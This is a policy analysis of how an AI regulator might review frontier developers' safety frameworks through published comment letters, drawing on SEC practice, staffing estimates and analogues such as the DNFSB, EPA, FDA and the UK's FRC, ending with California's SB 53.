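Hutton, Shu and Zheng (2022) concluded in *Regulatory transparency and the alignment of private and public enforcement* that the SEC and shareholders' lawyers converged on the same companies once letters were public. The 2020 working paper covers 382 lawsuits against companies that had also received letters about the years in dispute. Courts were less likely to dismiss suits filed after the SEC released the letters than suits filed before, and the later suits had larger settlements. Hutton and colleagues infer that the letters helped lawyers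 choose stronger cases.

That may be true, but lawyers who wait also have more time to find other evidence. The overlap between letters and lawsuits also changed less in the raw figures than in the regressions. In the two years before publication, 20.7 percent of the company-years in the study involved a letter and 7.6 percent a lawsuit. If the two had been unrelated, about 1.6 percent would have involved both, but the actual figure was 2.3 percent. After publication, the figure expected by chance was about 1.7 percent and the actual figure was 2.5 percent. In both periods, the overlap was about one and a half times what chance would produce. The researchers found a significant increase only after adjusting for other differences between companies, so the result depends on how good those adjustments were.

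The researchers repeated the analysis with SEC investigations, which stayed secret throughout, and found no significant change. This makes it less likely that a general change at the SEC explains the result.

When the SEC announced that it would publish the letters, it began asking every company under review to promise not to use staff comments as a defense in court. It had previously asked only some companies, often ones it was also investigating, so a published request could have revealed an investigation. The Bar Association committee objected at the time that the promise was one-sided, because a shareholder could tell a jury that a comment showed bad faith, but the company couldn't reply that staff had accepted its explanation. The SEC stopped asking for the promise in October 2016.

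An AI developer would have similar worries, and its lawyers would probably edit every answer with a future jury in mind. A regulator could reduce the problem by letting the developer publish its final explanation next to the original comment, so that anyone who saw the comment quoted could easily find the explanation.

### Which letters about AI would be safe to publish?

A careless release by the SEC usually hurts the company or its shareholders, but one by an AI regulator could help someone attack the public. For example, an official might ask Anthropic why it believes its classifiers block enough requests about chemical weapons. An honest answer might describe the kinds of wording that still get past them, which an attacker could use.

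Most comments wouldn't be this sensitive. If the official asks what baseline Anthropic uses for "significantly help", the question is about a sentence that is already public, and the answer is of no use to an attacker. So regulators can usually publish comments about clarity in full. Comments about adherence need more care, because an answer might reveal that a safeguard was switched off for a week. Answers about adequacy are the most likely to describe weaknesses in detail.

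A regulator should also consider whether the information will ever become safe to publish. Describing a security hole does much less harm once the developer has fixed it, so delaying publication makes sense. But a method for making a virus more dangerous will still be dangerous in ten years, and the regulator should never publish it.

| Option | What outsiders can see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
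| Full release | Every question and answer, while the framework is still in use | Some answers would help attackers |
| Delayed release | Everything, eventually | The framework may have changed, and some information never becomes safe |
| Redaction | Everything except the sensitive passages | Developers may hide passages that are only embarrassing |
| Summary | The issues officials choose to describe | Readers can't judge the answers for themselves |

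Current AI rules mostly use the last two options. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI transparency, lets developers redact the frameworks they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI give the EU's AI Office their full frameworks and publish summaries where that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

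The California rule would work reasonably well for comment letters, with one change taken from Rule 83. A developer should have to give the regulator the complete answer, not just keep it on file, because otherwise nobody outside the company could check whether a detail was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

Publishing summaries instead of the letters would be safer but would lose most of what the SEC studies suggest is useful. A line such as "staff asked one developer about its cybersecurity tests" gives a customer or a journalist nothing to follow up. Leaving out the name wouldn't protect the developer much, because there are so few developers that people in the industry could often guess which one it was.

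The regulator could also publish its question within ten days and mark the answer as withheld until the developer fixes the problem. Outsiders would then know about the question and could ask later what had happened to it. If the question itself points to the weakness, officials would have to withhold it too.

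## How much staff time does review take?

CorpFin reviews the annual reports of almost half of America's public companies each year with about 300 people. In the fiscal year ending September 2024, it reviewed about 3,400 reports from a pool of more than 7,400 companies. Each accountant reviewed an average of 35 reports, according to GAO's *Updating Assessments of Staff Procedures Could Improve Key Agency Operations* (2026).

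If an accountant has about 1,500 hours a year for reviews, after holidays, training and meetings, they can spend at most 43 hours on average on each of 35 reviews. The true figure must be lower, because the same accountants also work on transactional filings, the documents companies file when they sell shares, merge or ask shareholders to vote.

Transactional filings add a lot of work. The SEC Office of Inspector General counted 6,695 annual report reviews over fiscal years 2023 and 2024. In the same two years, staff screened 9,531 transactional filings to decide which needed review, and reviewed 3,352 of them, about 35 percent.

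Together that makes about 5,000 reviews a year. CorpFin's review program had 299 employees in early 2025, so if each worked 1,500 hours a year, the average review took about 89 hours. This estimate is generous because it includes the time of managers, support offices, second readers and the people who screened filings that nobody then reviewed. But it is a useful benchmark for an AI regulator, which would have to pay for all of that work too.

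Most of this work produces nothing the public can see, because only a quarter of annual reviews lead to a comment letter. In fiscal 2024, roughly 850 companies got one and about 2,550 did not. The volume of correspondence is still large because each letter brings a reply and sometimes another letter. The SEC's *FY 2025 Congressional Budget Justification* reports that the agency released 9,568 pieces of correspondence in fiscal 2023, though this includes letters from the division that oversees investment funds.

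A review also takes much longer on the calendar than in staff hours. First comments on a registration statement usually take 30 days, and the average exchange of letters lasts 54 days, but staff spend much of that time working on other filings or waiting for the company's lawyers.

### What changed after the departures of 2025

CorpFin is larger than its review program because it also writes rules and advises companies on what the rules mean. GAO's *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026) found that 58 of CorpFin's 429 employees left during fiscal 2025. Of these, 25 took early retirement or a payment to leave, 12 joined the government-wide deferred resignation program, and 21 left for other reasons.

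| Date | CorpFin staff |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 429 |
| May 2025 | 393 |
| December 2025 | 377 |
| Budget request for fiscal 2026 | 369 (full-time equivalents) |

The two middle figures come from the SEC's *Deferred Resignation Program (DRP) Participant Count Since 5/17/2025* (2026), and the last comes from its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025).

CorpFin's staff shrank as the administration sought a smaller federal workforce and a hiring freeze made it hard to replace people who left. GAO reports that by July 2025 the SEC had asked for exemptions to fill just 18 positions, nine of them two-year fellowships for accountants. Lack of money doesn't explain the decline. The SEC requested $184.8 million for CorpFin in fiscal 2026, slightly more than it spent in 2024, when the division had 60 more full-time equivalents. It also told Congress that its request for the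 whole agency was about $100 million more than it expected to need.

A 12 percent fall in staff, from 429 to 377, could mean a 44 percent cut in the reviews that CorpFin is free to use on companies that look risky. The three-year legal minimum requires about 2,470 reviews a year, and in fiscal 2024 CorpFin did about 3,400, or 930 more than the minimum. If the number of reviews falls in line with staff, to about 3,000, that margin shrinks to about 520.

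The real effect could be smaller if staff read less of each report, or larger if the people who left were unusually productive. GAO interviewed 61 employees across the SEC in mid-2025, and 33 said that departing colleagues had taken unique knowledge or specific expertise with them. GAO did not choose the 61 to represent the whole agency, but one would expect an employer that offers early retirement to lose such expertise. More than a third of the review program's staff and managers were eligible for some form of retirement in February 2025.

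### Who checks the reviewers?

Record-keeping also takes staff time, and it has been a recurring weakness at the SEC. In a 2017 evaluation of the whole review process, the Inspector General asked CorpFin to make every comment traceable.

Suppose a company complains that a comment makes no sense, and the examiner who wrote it has retired. If the examiner kept a record, a colleague can see which passage prompted the comment and what the examiner was worried about, rather than having to start again or drop the question. The record also lets a supervisor tell whether a comment came from a careful reading or was copied from last year's letter.

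The 2025 audit tested whether CorpFin had kept up the changes the Inspector General recommended in 2017, and reported no lapse. But in the 43 annual report reviews the auditors examined, staff had recorded the scope of the review, meaning what they had decided to read, only about 40 percent of the time. The auditors had no similar concerns about the transactional filings in their sample, perhaps because a company waiting to sell shares is quick to notice anything odd about its review.

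GAO found a third gap in March 2026. CorpFin had no documented way for supervisors to check whether staff followed review procedures, even though its own risk assessment lists failure to follow them among its highest risks. The division relied mostly on the second reader, who was a supervisor in only about 40 percent of reviews, and the filing review manual did not fully explain what the second reader should check.

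CorpFin officials replied that supervisors could not approve every step, given the number of filings and an average of five accountants per supervisor. GAO accepted this but suggested that supervisors check a sample of reviews, or only the riskiest ones. The SEC agreed to do so.

An AI regulator could do better than this with little staff time. If it reviewed 100 documents a year and sent three letters about each, a supervisor would have to read 300 letters a year, or a little more than one per working day.

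### What happens when staff are stretched?

If busy staff send fewer letters, as Gunny and Hermis found, whether a company gets a question depends partly on when it files, which is unfair to companies and unhelpful to investors. But managers can mostly predict these busy periods, because many companies end their financial year in December and file their annual reports within a few weeks of each other.

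Ege, Glenn and Robinson (2020), in *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality*, found that the quality of comment letters on periodic reports fell when an office received an unusually large number of transactional filings. This makes sense, because companies selling shares are waiting for an answer, which makes their filings more urgent than annual reports. Quality is hard to measure in any study like this, since a short letter might come from a lazy examiner or from one who went straight to the main problem.

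Managers can also respond to a surge by changing the review procedures. When filings jumped in 2021, CorpFin issued temporary guidance that gave staff more flexibility in conducting reviews, and it later added parts of it to its permanent manual. Some of the old steps were probably unnecessary. But a regulator that loosens its procedures whenever it is busy, and doesn't fully restore them afterwards, could end up doing much less thorough reviews without deciding to.

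An AI regulator's workload would be more like that of the office that gets unexpected transactional filings than that of the office with a predictable spring rush. Developers release models when the models are ready or when a competitor has just released one, and they don't announce release dates far ahead.

### How many people would an AI regulator need?

A rough estimate needs only a few quantities. The reviewers would read two kinds of document: safety frameworks, and the reports that developers publish with new models, which describe test results and safeguards. The number of staff-years is

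D × (F × Hf + M × Hm) × (1 + k(R − 1)) ÷ A

The symbols and some illustrative values are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| D | Number of developers | 12 |
| F | Framework versions per developer per year | 2 |
| Hf | Staff hours for the first round on a framework | 120 |
| M | Model reports per developer per year | 6 |
| Hm | Staff hours for the first round on a model report | 80 |
| R | Rounds of comments and replies | 3 |
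| k | Time for each later round, as a share of the first | 0.4 |
| A | Working hours per examiner per year | 1,500 |

For each developer, the first round takes 2 × 120 hours for frameworks and 6 × 80 hours for model reports, or 720 hours in total. For twelve developers, that is 8,640 hours. The second and third rounds each add 40 percent of that figure, which brings the total to 15,552 hours. At 1,500 hours per staff-year, this is a little over 10 staff-years.

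Nobody has measured most of these inputs for AI, but some can be checked against evidence. The figure of twelve developers matches the number of companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues assessed. Two framework versions a year is probably too low for the most active developers, since Anthropic put five into effect in less than five months of 2026. If every developer published five a year, the estimate would rise to about 16 staff-years, but that would overstate the work because an examiner who knows the previous version can concentrate on what changed.

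Reviewing an AI safety framework could take more or fewer rounds than reviewing an SEC filing. Companies going public receive an average of 3.8 letters, according to Lowry and colleagues, but they badly want the SEC to let the sale go ahead. Most annual reports get no letter. An AI developer with nothing to gain from a third letter may stop replying, which would save the regulator time but leave its comments unanswered.

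The SEC's average of 89 hours per review is the best available check on the illustrative hours. That average includes later rounds, so it should be compared with the illustrative totals for three rounds, which are 216 hours for a framework and 144 for a model report. The framework total is roughly two and a half times the SEC average. That seems reasonable for a new AI regulator, because its staff would have no accounting standards to check the text against and couldn't learn the job by reading thousands of similar documents.

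The time spent on each model report affects the estimate most, because there are so many reports, and each can be hundreds of pages long. Eighty hours would give two people a week each, which is enough to read a report and ask about obvious gaps. If they also had to work out whether a cybersecurity test was hard enough to reveal what the model could do, they might need three weeks each, or 240 hours in total. The estimate would then be about 24 staff-years.

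| Change to the illustrative values | Staff-years |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One round instead of three | 6 |
| SEC average of 89 hours per document, all rounds included | 6 |
| 3.8 rounds, as for companies going public | 12 |
| Five framework versions a year | 16 |
| 240 hours for each model report | 24 |
| Five framework versions and 240 hours for each model report | 29 |

The estimate covers only reading and writing letters. A regulator that also ran its own tests, or sent people to inspect a developer's safeguards, would need many more staff and a lot of computing power.

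An AI regulator could also manage with fewer staff if it didn't read everything. CorpFin rarely reads a whole annual report, and an AI regulator could likewise skip a report on a small update to an existing model. But there are so few developers that it would make sense to read every new framework at least once.

### What the estimate leaves out

Before the departures, about 70 percent of CorpFin's staff worked in the review program, and the rest mostly wrote rules or gave advice. In the same proportions, an AI regulator with 10 examiners would have a total staff of about 15, and one with 24 would have about 35. A new body might need more, because it would have to write its procedures from scratch and remove dangerous details from letters before publishing them.

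The formula also treats staff as interchangeable. Safety frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and hardly anyone is an expert in all three. If the regulator wants two people to read every document, as CorpFin does, it needs at least two specialists in each field, plus lawyers. So it probably can't manage with many fewer than ten people, even if the workload requires only six.

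Small teams are also more vulnerable to departures. CorpFin lost about 14 percent of its staff in a year and could still move accountants between industry offices. A team of ten that lost the same share would lose one or two people, and one of them might be the only person who could judge whether a virology test was informative.

CorpFin's fiscal 2026 budget request is about $500,000 per full-time equivalent, including technology and other non-salary costs. At that rate, 24 examiners would cost $12 million a year, which is very little for a national government. Frontier developers can offer experienced researchers far more than an ordinary government salary, often with shares in the company. Doubling the rate to attract better specialists would bring the total to $24 million. It would be harder to persuade Congress or a parliament to let officials earn that much than to fund it.

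The regulator doesn't need to match these offers for everyone it hires. A lawyer who is good at spotting vague promises can do much of the work on clarity, and government can hire lawyers. The regulator needs technical specialists mainly for questions about adherence and adequacy. Developers will also find these questions the easiest to deflect if the person asking doesn't understand the answer.

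Some examiners will leave to work for the developers they have been questioning. Those developers will gain someone who knows what a clear framework looks like, but an examiner who hopes for a job at Anthropic or OpenAI next year may not want to send either of them an embarrassing letter this year. A waiting period before examiners can join a company they have reviewed would help, though it would also put off some good applicants. Publishing the letters also gives some protection, because people other than a future employer will read them.

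Model reports may arrive in surges. Seventy-two a year is an average of six a month, but suppose twelve arrive in the same month and the regulator has 24 examiners, who together have about 3,000 working hours a month. At 240 hours per report, the first round alone would take 2,880 hours, leaving the examiners almost no time for frameworks or for replies to earlier letters.

The regulator could borrow people from other agencies or keep some spare capacity, but legislators tend to see spare capacity as waste. More likely, the regulator would postpone framework reviews, as CorpFin did with its routine annual reviews after the 2025 shutdown. It should decide in advance what to drop. The Inspector General recommended in 2025 that CorpFin consider such a plan, and the division agreed.

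### Could AI do some of the reading?

In 2022 a contractor recommended that the SEC use machine learning and AI to help assign filings to staff, screen registration statements from repeat filers and document annual reviews. Some of the ideas were supposed to be "Quick Wins", but CorpFin was still considering many of them in June 2025, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General.

Only 24 of the 109 staff who answered the auditors' survey thought that any part of the review process could be automated. But when asked to explain their answers, 49 of the 91 who responded gave examples of things a computer might do, such as searching the SEC's systems for relevant information or calculating financial ratios. They seem to have objected to the idea that software could replace their judgment, rather than to the software itself. The survey is also from March 2025, and AI models have improved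 a great deal since then.

The most obvious use of software in reviewing safety frameworks is comparing versions. A program could easily have flagged every place where xAI changed "would" to "may". A language model could also point out a promise that had moved to a vaguer section, and check whether a model report includes every test the framework requires. If tools like these halved the hours for the first round, the initial estimate would fall from about ten staff-years to five.

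Two things could reduce the time these tools save. Developers can also use them to write longer answers, which staff then have to read. And the best language models come from the companies under review. An examiner who used Claude to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's framework would be relying on Anthropic's product to criticise Anthropic, and would be sending Anthropic confidential material unless the regulator ran the model on its own computers. Using a competitor's model as a second check would reduce that reliance, but competitors might overlook some of the same weaknesses.

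### Do governments already have enough people?

The EU's AI Office, which oversees the bloc's rules for general-purpose AI, had a little over 125 staff in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had more than 100 technical staff. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was much smaller. These figures have probably changed since, but a team of 15 to 35 people would have been a modest addition to the EU or UK body and a large one to the American center.

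Most of these people already have other jobs. The UK institute's researchers build and run tests, and moving twenty of them to letter-writing would mean fewer tests. The skills also differ. Someone excellent at eliciting dangerous capabilities from a model may be poor at noticing that "may be reviewed" doesn't commit a company to anything, and may not enjoy a year of looking for such phrases. A small team of lawyers and policy specialists inside an existing body would probably take the least staff time, and they could ask the technical staff for a few days' help with the hardest questions.

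## How have other agencies that can only comment fared?

CorpFin can hold up a share sale, so its results are a poor guide to what comments achieve when the regulator has less power. Four other bodies are a better guide. They review nuclear weapons plants, government-approved construction projects, new foods and British company accounts, and their officials cannot simply withhold permission in these reviews.

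### Nuclear weapons plants

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) deals with the hazards most like those of frontier AI: rare accidents that could kill many people, in places outsiders can't easily enter. Congress created it in 1988, after accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl raised doubts about whether the Department of Energy (DOE) could police its own weapons plants. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains that the board oversees about 100 facilities but cannot write regulations or impose penalties.

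Instead, it has a right to an answer. The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out the procedure:

1. The board sends the Secretary of Energy a draft recommendation and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It then sends the final version and publishes it, unless the material is classified.
3. The Secretary has 45 days, or up to 90 with an extension, to accept or reject it in writing and publish the response.
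4. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board must reaffirm or revise the recommendation. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to Congress.
5. If the Secretary accepts, a plan is due within 90 days, and the department normally has a year to carry it out.

A Secretary can refuse, but has to do so twice in public. If the board believes the threat is imminent or severe, the President decides.

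The board questions whether safety measures are adequate, not just whether they are clearly described. The designers of a plutonium plant in South Carolina assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and get out before radiation reached them. The board pointed out that DOE's other plutonium plants did not rely on this assumption, and asked for a report. It needs engineers to ask questions like this, and about 65 percent of its roughly 110 staff hold technical jobs. Some of them work permanently at five of the ten sites and publish weekly reports on what they see.

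DOE's *Board Recommendations* lists 63 formal recommendations since 1990, of which three remain open. Almost half date from the first five years, and only four from the last ten. The board now does most of its work through less formal letters. In fiscal 2024 it sent 20 letters about safety problems, half of which required a report from DOE.

For almost thirty years no Secretary rejected a recommendation outright, according to the campaign group Savannah River Site Watch. The first one rejected concerned a plant in South Carolina that handles tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons. In June 2019 the board warned that a fire or explosion there could give a significant number of people fatal doses of radiation. According to DNFSB's *Recommendation 2019-02* (2019), DOE had answered earlier warnings by improving its safety controls, "only to allow those controls to be downgraded" some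 years later.

DOE refused that September, the board reaffirmed its recommendation in December, and DOE refused again in January 2020. NNSA, the part of DOE that runs the weapons plants, argued in its *Notice of Availability of the Report* (2020) that it had already started, and in some cases finished, the work the board wanted. It was also planning a new building that could withstand earthquakes. But DOE did not make the commitment the board had asked for, one that would outlast the current managers.

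The board then used a weaker tool, telling DOE in 2023 to report every year on safety improvements at the tritium plant. DOE missed the report due in April 2026.

The board is meant to have five members and needs three for a quorum, which it lost in January 2025. Since October 2025 it has had only one member, Patricia Lee, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). GAO warned that after a year without a quorum, the board could essentially offer only non-binding advice, with no formal recommendations for the Secretary to accept or reject.

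In fiscal 2025 DOE still provided more than 3,000 documents in response to 181 requests. But in July 2026 the board told Congress that it faced the worst access problems in its history (DNFSB 2026). DOE had refused eight requests outright in six months, and some of the refusals ended access that the board's staff had been given for years. Officials said that some of the material was "pre-decisional" or outside the board's remit. As a result, the board could not review electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray current at a plant in Texas.

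In April, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board asked the Secretary of Energy to explain the department's plans within 30 days (DNFSB, 2026). Lee had received no reply when she wrote to Congress in July. Neugeboren (2026) reported in November that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada test site.

The missing quorum may have made the board easier for DOE to ignore. One of the documents DOE refused to hand over was a schedule of experiments, which it had sent the board regularly until February 2025, a month after the quorum lapsed. But a new administration had also taken office that January, and DOE officials told GAO that the state of the board did not affect their daily dealings with it.

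### Environmental impact statements

Before a US government agency approves a large mine, highway or pipeline, it usually has to write an environmental impact statement, which describes the likely damage and the alternatives. Section 309 of the Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review these statements and comment in writing. EPA must also make its comments public, as its *Environmental Impact Statements; Notice of Availability* (2018) notes. The agency that wrote the statement normally allowed at least 45 days for comments and answered them in its final version. It could then approve the project even if EPA objected.

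An EPA headquarters office and ten regional offices share the work of reviewing environmental impact statements, which makes the staff hard to count. Agencies completed well over a hundred final statements a year in the 2010s, many of them hundreds of pages long.

From 1984 until 2018, EPA gave each draft environmental impact statement a two-part grade. One of four letter grades, from LO ("lack of objections") to EU ("environmentally unsatisfactory"), rated the project. A number from 1 to 3 rated the document, with 3 meaning that it was inadequate. EPA thus reviewed the project's merits separately from the quality of disclosure, and a well-written statement about an environmentally unsatisfactory project could get EU-1.

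In February 2010, EPA gave the draft environmental impact statement for the PolyMet copper and nickel mine in Minnesota an EU-3, its lowest possible rating. The agencies responsible for the statement could legally have proceeded anyway, but they spent almost four years writing a new draft. In 2014 EPA rated the new draft EC-2, which meant that EPA still had concerns and wanted more information.

The same mine also shows why written comments matter, since a commenter with no veto loses most of its influence if nobody else knows what it said. In 2018, this time commenting under a different law, EPA staff drafted criticisms of a water permit that Minnesota was preparing for the mine. They read the criticisms to state officials over the phone instead of sending them, which kept them out of the public record until a leak exposed the call. Minnesota's Supreme Court later sent the permit back to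 the state.

EPA stopped grading in October 2018. A political appointee ended the grades with a memo, without asking for public comment, according to Environmental Protection Network's *EPN and Save EPA Oppose Ending NEPA Rating System*. Industry groups had long wanted the grades to end, according to Venable's *E&E News quotes Fred Wagner on the White House discontinuance* (2018). Earlier that year, the White House had proposed abolishing the reviews altogether, which would have required an act of Congress.

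EPA still had to write comments, so strictly speaking the public lost no information. But NRDC's *EPA Clouds Transparency for Environmental Impact Statements* objected that people living near a project would now have to work through highly technical letters to find out how worried EPA was. A grade is also much easier for a local reporter to put in a headline than forty pages on groundwater.

EPA's strongest remaining option is a referral. If it finds a project unsatisfactory, it must publish that finding and refer the matter to the Council on Environmental Quality, a small White House office that can mediate, publish its own view or take the dispute to the President. The 2018 memo described referrals as "rare", and all federal agencies together had made fewer than 30 in the roughly forty years to the mid-2010s.

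The referral may now be even weaker. In 2025 the Council withdrew its regulations on impact statements, including the timetable for referrals and the general duty to respond to comments. Section 309 remains in force because only Congress can repeal it.

### New foods

Since the 1990s, developers of genetically engineered crops have consulted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling food made from them, although the law usually doesn't require it.

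The developer decides whether its food is safe and sends the FDA a summary of its evidence, and officials ask questions. According to FindLaw's *Guide On Consultation Procedures*, the consultation ends when the two sides have resolved all safety and regulatory issues. The FDA then sends a letter saying that it has no further questions and that the developer remains responsible for the food, and publishes the letter in an online inventory. A February 2026 seed industry guide (ASTA, 2026) stresses that nobody expects the FDA to carry out an exhaustive review.

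Daily Intake's *FDA encourages participation in voluntary plant biotechnology consultation program* (2019) reports that the FDA had assisted with 184 of these consultations between 1995 and April 2019. That is fewer than eight a year, so a small group of specialists within the FDA's much larger food program can handle them. In one of them, the company Calyxt consulted the FDA about a soybean it had gene-edited to produce a healthier oil, although it could have sold the soybean without doing so.

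Companies have several reasons to ask the FDA anyway. The law requires formal approval before a developer sells a crop containing a new substance that experts don't generally recognize as safe. A company that misjudges whether it needs approval could face a recall. The FDA also writes in *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* that it "anticipates that the developer will participate" before selling a new variety.

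The buyers probably matter even more. Grain companies mix crops from thousands of farms, so one doubtful variety can contaminate a whole shipment. In 2000, food makers recalled taco shells and other products after tests found StarLink, a corn that the government had approved only for animals. After that, grain buyers had good reason to ask a seed company for its FDA letter. A few large companies developed most of the crops and wanted to keep selling to the same buyers for decades, so skipping the consultation would have put their whole business at risk to save a little time.

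In 2001 the FDA proposed making consultation compulsory, but it never finished the rule. Its 2024 guidance on genome-edited plants kept consultation voluntary and offered some developers a simpler meeting instead. The 2026 industry guide still describes consultation as voluntary.

The FDA's system for food ingredients supports the critics' objection that a custom doesn't protect anyone from a company that ignores it. A company can decide for itself that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) and start using it. It may notify the FDA, which aims to answer within 180 days, and the company hopes for a letter saying that the FDA has no questions. FDA staff have handled more than a thousand notices this way. But a company that expects a bad answer can ask the FDA to stop evaluating its notice, or never submit one.

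Many companies don't tell the FDA when they declare a substance safe. Researchers estimated in 2011 that this had happened with about 1,000 substances. The GAO had concluded in 2010 that the FDA generally didn't know about such decisions, so it couldn't check them.

In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill, and more than 130 went to hospital, after eating a frozen lentil dish from the company Daily Harvest. The suspected cause was tara flour, an ingredient nobody had notified the FDA about. The agency asked about its safety only after people got sick, and announced in 2024 that it did not qualify as "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS).

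In March 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to look into ending companies' right to approve their own ingredients in private. The FDA had relied on voluntary notices for almost thirty years and was now considering making them compulsory.

The custom held for crops but not for ingredients because engineered crops were few, controversial and hard to hide, and a handful of large companies made them. Thousands of firms make or use food ingredients, and restaurant customers have never heard of most of them. Frontier AI looks more like crops in this respect, because it has a dozen well-known developers, who could hardly release a major model unnoticed.

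### British company accounts

The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) does almost the same job as CorpFin's staff when they review annual reports. It reads company accounts and writes to the directors if something looks wrong. Directors normally have 28 days to reply. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate reporting FRC publishes annual review of corporate reporting*, the FRC sends a "substantive letter" when it needs more information to understand a report.

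The FRC can back these letters with court action. Under the Companies Act 2006, it can require a company and its directors to hand over documents and give explanations if it thinks the accounts may break the rules. If it isn't satisfied, it can ask a court to declare the accounts defective and order the directors to prepare new ones. The court can make directors who knowingly approved defective accounts pay for this personally.

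The FRC and the review panel that preceded it have rarely come close to a court hearing. Directors usually agree to change the accounts first, which spares them the cost and publicity of a case and spares the FRC the risk of losing.

The FRC publishes less than the SEC. It names the companies it has reviewed and summarizes many of the cases, but it keeps the letters private. When a company makes a significant correction, the FRC can ask it to tell shareholders in its next report that the FRC's review prompted the change.

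The FRC, which also sets accounting standards and inspects auditors, reviewed 222 companies in the 2024/25 cycle, 38 percent of them in the FTSE 350, an index of large companies listed in London. FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Reporting* (2025) reports that a smaller share of reviews led to substantive letters or corrected accounts than before. Linklaters' *FRC outlines expectations for 2025/26 corporate reporting* adds that smaller companies still produced worse reports than those in the FTSE 350. The decline in letters and corrections could be due to better accounts or to gentler questioning by the FRC.

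Carillion is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. The construction company collapsed in January 2018 with debts of several billion pounds. The FRC had raised concerns about its 2015 accounts, and two parliamentary committees later criticized the FRC for failing to follow them up and for being too timid in using its powers. The power to go to court gives directors a reason to answer, but only if officials keep asking until the answer makes sense.

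An official review in 2018 recommended a new regulator that could order changes to accounts without going to court. Successive governments promised one, but by the end of 2025 Parliament had not passed a law to create it.

### What made recipients act?

| Process | Must the recipient answer? | What the public sees | What officials can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNFSB | Yes, by set deadlines | Recommendations, replies and letters | Tell Congress or the President |
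| EPA | Agencies had to respond in the final statement | Comments, with grades until 2018 | Refer the project to the White House |
| FDA, engineered crops | No | The FDA's reply and details of the crop | Act against an unlawful food |
| FDA, food ingredients | No | Notices and replies, but not the ingredients companies never report | Act against an unlawful food |
| FRC | Yes, if it makes a formal demand | Company names and some summaries | Ask a court to order new accounts |

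The Secretary of Energy's legal duty to answer the DNFSB worked well for about three decades. It then failed badly, because the only consequence of missing a deadline is that Congress hears about it. This is partly because one government body is overseeing another, and nobody is going to fine a cabinet secretary. A court could fine an AI company for ignoring a letter, so the same duty could work better on AI developers if the law penalized failure to answer.

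Publicity helped EPA most when it came as a grade that people could understand at a glance. Opponents of a project could quote the grade in court, in the press and at town meetings. But PolyMet's low grade came with detailed criticisms, and the agencies may have feared losing a lawsuit over the gaps EPA identified more than they feared bad publicity.

Customer demand best explains the FDA's success with crops, since the agency asked for little and usually had no legal right to insist. A grain buyer wants the FDA's letter because a recall would cost the buyer money. But a bank that uses an AI model to answer customers' emails loses nothing directly if someone else uses the same model to design a pathogen. The bank might still ask for the AI regulator's letter, but probably only if its insurer or its banking regulator told it to.

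A reserve power seems to work best when the agency could realistically use it. The FRC can plausibly take a company to court, and correcting the accounts is cheaper than fighting the case. EPA's referral was a weaker threat because the White House office receiving it worked for the same President as the agency proposing the project.

The comparison is rough because the comments go to government departments in two cases and to private companies in the others. Companies that dislike a rule can lobby against it, but they usually can't stop the regulator's staff from attending meetings. We also can't know how the PolyMet case would have turned out without the grade.

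But the DNFSB and EPA were much easier to weaken than the laws behind them suggest. Congress left section 309 and the DNFSB's right of access in place. However, a memo ended EPA's grades, DOE officials cited another memo when they cut the board's access, and the board lost its power to make recommendations because nobody filled its empty seats. Companies waiting to sell shares wanted the SEC's staff back when the agency shut down in 2025, but DOE had no similar reason to want the safety board's work to resume.

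## Which AI laws and bills let someone question a safety framework?

American AI laws mostly require developers to publish safety frameworks and punish those that break their own. They contain much less about who may ask a developer what its framework means. The EU's AI Act gives officials the power to ask, and a bill in Congress would give it to licensed private assessors.

Four questions show how close a law or bill comes to comment without a veto:

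- May an official or an outside assessor question the framework?
- Must the developer answer?
- Is the exchange public?
- Can anyone block a release?

### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the security of unreleased models.

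A developer can arguably meet SB 53's requirement to describe its approach to outside testing by writing that it "may consider" such testing, and the law doesn't assign any official to ask what that means. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their own models. It must review the incident reports, but the law doesn't mention reviewing frameworks.

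Under SB 53, the state attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish a compliant framework, doesn't follow its framework, or misleads people about whether it does. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and the law gives nobody the power to stop a release. The attorney general's staff would presumably ask many questions before suing, but only if they suspected a violation.

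The penalty for breaking a framework may encourage vague wording. A developer that promises to test its models every three months and waits five has broken the law, but it probably hasn't if it promised only to test "as appropriate". The developer's lawyers will prefer the vaguer promise, and SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to challenge it.

SB 53 comes closest to requiring an explanation when a developer changes its framework. Within 30 days of a material change, the developer must publish the new version and a justification. If xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework today, and the change counted as material, it would have to say why. But the explanation could be one bland sentence, and nobody would be responsible for asking a follow-up question.

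The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban isn't limited to published documents, so it should already cover a developer's written answer to an official in a comment process.

### New York and Illinois

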